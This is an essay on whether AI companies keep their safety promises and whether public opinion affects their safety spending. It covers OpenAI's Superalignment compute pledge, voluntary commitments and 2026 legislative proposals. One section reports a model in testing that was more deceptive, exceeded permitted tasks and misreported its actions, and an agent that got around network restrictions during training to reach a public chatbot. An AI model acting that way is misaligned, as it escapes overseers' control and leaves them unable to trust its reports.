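In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

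The wording of OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with six people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said that OpenAI never set out how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

The words "to date" also limit the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year, and OpenAI gave the team 5 units a year. If the company's total then grew to 1,000 units a year, the team's share would be only 0.5%, and OpenAI could still say it was keeping its promise.

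All six of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team got 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute.

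Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. OpenAI had publicly promised compute to the team, but Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Without Sutskever, they said, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its compute. One source said that the problems had been there from the start.

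Staff continued to leave after that. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would honour the promise. The company answered that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". This wording broadened the purpose from controlling superintelligence to AI safety in general, and no longer specified four years.

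The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't broken its promise. To check, outsiders would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that it has since used for safety. But the promise was a very poor guide to what the Superalignment team would get.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

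Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 specific actions. For each company, they looked for evidence of each action in material the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%.

The average conceals large differences between actions:

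| Action | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses of their models are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed types of risk | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
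| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on actions that were cheap or good for business. For example, describing what a model can do also advertises it, and all 16 companies got credit for taking part in a forum because they had joined the same government-run consortium.

None of the commitments set a level of safety spending. The closest was the commitment on trust and safety teams, which a company could meet by showing that its team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, both because of their teams' authority. So none of the 16 companies got credit for showing that it gave its team enough money or staff.

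These scores measure what companies published, which may be less than what they did. This problem is most serious for security. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the average score was 17%. Some of them may have had good security but kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The scoring also required a lot of judgement, and the two people who independently scored each item agreed 76% of the time.

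A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so the first group probably had better practices to begin with.

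At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made further commitments centred on safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies later published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%.

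The Seoul scores can't be compared with the White House scores, because the Seoul scores measure how good the frameworks are, not whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes an approach in which outside reviewers turn vague commitments into specific controls, which are easier to test. For example, "we will limit access to our models" could become a requirement that two named managers approve every copy of the model weights that leaves a secure server. Financial auditors already work this way. They could check safety spending too if a company first decided what to count and then let them inspect its records.

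### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on advanced AI. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, during both training and use;
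- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported in *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* that Elon Musk of xAI compared the arrangement to "grading each other’s homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own.

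It's too early to tell whether the companies will keep to the accord. Parts of it will be easier to check than the Roundtable statement, because a company either has an outside auditor or doesn't. But the accord doesn't set a spending amount, so a company could comply with a small team and a brief annual audit. Some signatories may also have already had similar controls, so their compliance would show little about the accord's effect.

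A fair test would record what each company had in place before September 2026 and compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon could serve as a rough comparison, because Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but neither was among the reported signatories.

### OpenAI holds back a model

The day before the accord, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

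This is evidence that OpenAI's safety standards affect important business decisions. The company gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference, while rivals were releasing new models every few weeks.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The decision to wait is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that customers couldn't see.

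OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited because it kept refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That work may help shape later versions of GPT-6.

In a separate decision that month, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later.

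This fits OpenAI's promise in a post to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The promise is hard to test because OpenAI alone decides what is needed, so if it never paused again, it could say that it had never needed to.

### Wanting a rule but not acting alone

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger of runaway AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic kept releasing new models after Amodei's call. The company wrote in its prospectus that most measures to pace AI development would need the whole industry to take part.

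Amodei's position may look hypocritical, but a company can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. Suppose two rival developers are each deciding whether to pause for a month:

- Pausing costs a company 1 in delayed sales.
- If its rival doesn't pause, it also loses customers worth 3.
- Each company that pauses lowers the expected cost of an accident by 1 for both companies.

A company that pauses alone gives up 4 and gains only 1 in safety, a net loss of 3. If both pause, each gives up 1 and gains 2, so each is better off by 1. The head of either company could sincerely argue for a rule that binds both, and keep releasing models until such a rule exists.

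But an insincere chief executive could behave in the same way. A chief executive risks little by calling for a common rule if the rule is unlikely to come, and on the day of the accord Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Support for a particular bill with penalties would be better evidence, especially if the bill had a real chance of passing and would cost the company money. Steps that a company can take alone without falling far behind, such as publishing what it spends on safety, would also be better evidence.

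Signing the accord doesn't show who is sincere either. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang all signed it, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether to slow down, so a signature is a poor guide to what any one of their companies will do.

### Which promises predict behaviour

The evidence only partly supports the idea that companies keep promises that are specific, funded, dated and easy to check. OpenAI's 20% promise named a percentage and a period, so it was more specific than almost any other promise about AI safety, but the team still didn't get the compute. The promise lacked a guaranteed place in the quarterly budget, an agreed way of counting the compute, and an outsider who could check. Capital budgets usually have all three, and they predict spending much better.

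Self-interest may matter as much as any of these features. Companies carry out most of their investment plans because they expect to make money from them, and the White House commitments they met most often were cheap or useful to them. No study seems to have compared promises that differ only in whether they are funded, or only in whether outsiders can check them, so it isn't clear how much each feature affects whether companies keep their promises.

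There is therefore little reason to treat the opinions executives give Just Capital as a forecast of what their companies will spend. A board-approved budget figure would be more informative, though the Japanese results suggest that it would still leave much of the variation between companies unexplained.

The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion commitment will be a useful test, because it is for a specific sum and the period ends in March 2027. But the money isn't reserved for AI safety, so the foundation could keep its promise while spending very little on safety.

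## Whether public opinion changes what companies do

Public pressure has changed some of the products that AI companies sell and some of the contracts they take. No published evidence shows that it has changed how much a developer spends on safety. Public opinion could affect that spending through customers, investors, staff or the law. Only the law could set a minimum for every company, and by December 2026 Congress had passed none of the three main proposals on frontier AI.

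### Customers

Americans worry about AI but are using it more. In April 2026, 72% of people in Just Capital's survey used AI in their personal lives, and 49% of those with jobs used it at work, up from 36% in January. The same survey found that safety and security was the public's top concern about AI.

These figures overstate use among all adults, because the survey left out the 20% of people who neither used AI nor were interested in it. Counting them as non-users lowers personal use from 72% to about 58%. Use at work probably did rise, because Just Capital left out even more people (28%) in January. If employed people qualified for the survey at the same rate as everyone else, use at work rose from about 26% to 39%.

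Customers who care about safety may still use AI more because they see no safer product to switch to. In February 2026 they had a clearer choice. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the US military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

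Many users reacted at once. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites data from the app tracker Sensor Tower showing that on 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were almost four times as high as the day before, and downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country.

The loss to OpenAI was small, though. QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, claimed 2.5 million supporters, but that number includes people who only made a pledge or shared a post. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) considers a much larger hypothetical loss of 10 million users, one in twenty of them a paying subscriber. That would cost OpenAI about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of its 2026 revenue target.

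Some of the boycotters were not thinking of safety. The campaign began in January as a protest against OpenAI president Greg Brockman's donations to President Trump's super PAC. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* describes a software developer who was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and cancelled when they heard about the donations.

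ChatGPT was also losing market share before the Pentagon deal. Its share of the chatbot market fell from over 86% in 2024 to about 64.5% in early 2026, while that of Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5% within a year, according to Mint's *AI market rivalry is intensifying to threaten software services* (2026). By June, ChatGPT's share was below half, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a slightly lower safety score than OpenAI that summer, so most of the customers who moved did not go to a company with a better safety score.

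Users can get a company to reverse a decision about a product they like. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after users objected, but retired it for good six months later. This pressure had little to do with safety and may have worked against it, since OpenAI had earlier withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered users too much.

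There is no good evidence that customers have paid more for a safer chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small survey in which 57% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would downgrade, switch or quit if the price rose by 25%, or $5 on a $20 subscription, with nothing in return. More safety work might add far less to the price. Anthropic's safety compute is roughly 2% of its revenue, so doubling it and charging customers for the full increase would add about 40 cents to a $20 subscription. Nobody seems to have asked customers about an increase of that size.

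### Investors

A small majority of the investors in Just Capital's April survey wanted companies to spend more than 5% of AI investment on safety, but shareholders have not voted for anything so demanding. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, proposed that the company report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had for the technology. The proposal got about 37.5% of the vote. A report costs little, so a proposal to set a safety budget would probably have received fewer votes. The comparison is loose because many of the people Just Capital surveyed are analysts with no shares to vote.

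At several frontier developers, outside investors couldn't impose a safety budget even if they all agreed. The clearest example is Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe these classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
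|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9% on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on ordinary matters, from one share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
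| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

If public investors proposed that Anthropic spend at least 10% of its research compute on safety, the founders could defeat the proposal with their single Class F share, even if every other shareholder supported it. Outside investors also have less than the full 49.9% of the vote, because each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. They could decide the outcome only if most of the founders failed to agree, in which case the Class F vote generally follows the Class A votes.

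The board has more say over the budget than shareholders do, and the trust elects four of the board's seven members, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The four trustees in office in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

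This structure also protects the safety budget from investors who want to cut it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that its mission could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Whether that leads to more safety spending depends on the founders and the directors. The founders will keep their share until the number of them remaining has been below three for 90 days, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the final prospectus adds another 450 days.

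Investors can still refuse to supply money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, far more than the cash it holds. It will need a great deal of revenue or new capital, so it has a reason to keep investors happy even though they can't outvote the founders. But demand at the listing was strong enough for Anthropic to price its shares above the planned range, and buyers evidently didn't insist on more control over safety or anything else.

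Founders have similar power at other developers. Elon Musk owns about 42% of the economic interest in SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, and controls more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes, shareholder activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

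Trusts and boards with a mission have a poor record of overriding investors. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on the three companies, including Anthropic, that have tried such an arrangement. Of the other two, one failed badly in the attempt and one has already had a crisis.

### Staff

Employees have forced some of the clearest changes of course at AI companies, though not always towards caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff, venture capitalists and Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed for his return. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Many staff held valuable shares, and their campaign weakened a board that OpenAI had designed to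 put its mission before profit.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but it was about a contract and a policy, and there is no sign that it increased spending on safety.

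Resignations over safety have had less visible results. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman accepted the criticism and said the company was committed to doing more. OpenAI did not publish a larger safety budget, but that month, after press reports, it released former employees from agreements that had discouraged them from criticising the company. That made it easier for others to speak out, so resignations may affect budgets indirectly, by informing the public.

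### How often majorities get their way

Much of the research on opinion and policy concerns the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each one within four years and compared the results with the views of middle-income people, high-income people and organised interest groups. After they controlled for the views of the other two groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted.

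They also found that the government adopted a policy only about 43% of the time when 80% of the public supported it. If AI follows the same pattern, independent safety standards, which 86% supported in Quinnipiac's poll, would have a bit less than an even chance of becoming law within four years. This is a crude base rate, since the data are old and cover everything from taxes to foreign policy.

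Critics doubt that the rich have so much more influence on policy than everyone else. Bashir (2015) showed that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes because their views are so similar to those of the rich. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the policies. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and people on middle incomes 47%.

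This dispute may not matter much for AI. In Just Capital's January survey, executives were more likely than the public to want AI overseen more strictly than social media, so regulation doesn't clearly set the rich against everyone else. A bigger obstacle is that the American system of government makes any new law hard to pass. The critics don't dispute that even very popular changes often fail.

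Government spending seems to follow opinion more closely. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of spending the public wants, P is the amount the government spends, and R is how much more people ask for. Research in the US, Britain and Canada found that governments tended to raise spending on prominent issues such as defence when people wanted more, and that people then asked for less.

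The thermostatic model, in which people want less of an increase in spending as actual spending rises, works only if people have some idea of how much is being spent. They can learn that a defence budget has gone up, but hardly any AI developer publishes its safety spending. A company could therefore double or halve its safety budget without the public noticing and changing what it asks for.

### The federal proposals of 2026

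In January 2025, 73% of Americans wanted developers to follow mandatory safety measures and get a government board's approval before releasing advanced models, according to an AI Policy Institute poll for Transformer. Only 7% preferred no regulation. Nearly two years later, no federal law required such approval. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress:

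- the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan;
- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

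None of these main provisions sets a minimum safety budget or requires developers to disclose their safety budgets. The same seems to be true of the laws already in force. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to disclose their spending. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, US accounting rules require it to publish its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety.

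The closest rule is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The code gives no figure, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether 2% or 20% is appropriate.

The proposals would still raise some companies' safety spending, because evaluations and liability cost money. Requiring a minimum share of spending to go to safety could do less good than these rules, since developers could meet it by reclassifying work they already do as safety work.

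### Why broad support may have little effect

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, just as few do because of asteroid defence, so a politician can ignore a popular AI bill without losing many votes. Those who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Data centres became prominent in several midterm races, but residents who oppose them often worry about electricity bills and water, which have little to do with how safe a model is.

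AI safety is also technical, so a voter who wants "independent safety standards" probably has no opinion about who should write them or which models they should cover. Lawmakers can therefore pass a weak bill and say they did what the public asked, and few voters will realize the bill is weak.

The opponents of AI regulation are well organised. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants less regulation of AI, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Such donations are worthwhile because a strict law could cost a developer billions, while each voter gains too little from the law to spend much time or money on it. However, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

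### Signs that public pressure already works

Public opinion may matter more than the list of failed bills suggests. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had supported the ban. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Popular proposals can take several attempts to become law, and they often lose their most expensive provisions before they pass.

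Investors seem to expect politics to affect AI companies. AI shares swung sharply in November 2026, partly because of fears that Democrats would crack down on the industry after the midterms, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A company that expects stricter rules may prepare for them early, so public opinion could raise safety spending before any law passes.

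Company leaders' public statements have also moved closer to public opinion. Many AI company employees signed the letter on pacing AI in July 2026, and the heads of several developers supported a slowdown in September. But this agreement doesn't show that the public persuaded anyone. The Hugging Face incident in July could have alarmed voters, employees and chief executives separately. Executives could also have influenced the public, because people may worry more about AI when the executives who build it say that it is dangerous.

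### How to detect influence

A stronger test would follow safety budgets before and after an event that changes public opinion without telling the companies anything new about their models. A popular film about an AI disaster would be better for this than a real accident. Researchers could then compare developers that sell mainly to consumers, who have more to fear from public anger, with developers that sell mainly to businesses:

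effect = (change in safety share at consumer developers) − (change in safety share at business developers)

If the share rose from 5% to 7% in the first group and from 5% to 6% in the second, the estimated effect of public pressure would be 1 percentage point. For this estimate to be valid, the share would need to have followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. With only a few frontier developers, one company's unrelated decision could easily produce a difference of that size, so researchers would want monthly figures and several such events.

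The Pentagon dispute nearly met the needs of such a study, because it turned many users against one developer and towards another within a weekend. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly published safety spending figures in February 2026, so outsiders can't check whether either budget changed.

Researchers can use an experiment to test whether public opinion influences companies through the law. Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a randomly chosen half of the state legislators they studied the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A similar study could give half of a state's legislators local results on an AI safety bill, ideally from a poll that also told voters what the bill would cost.
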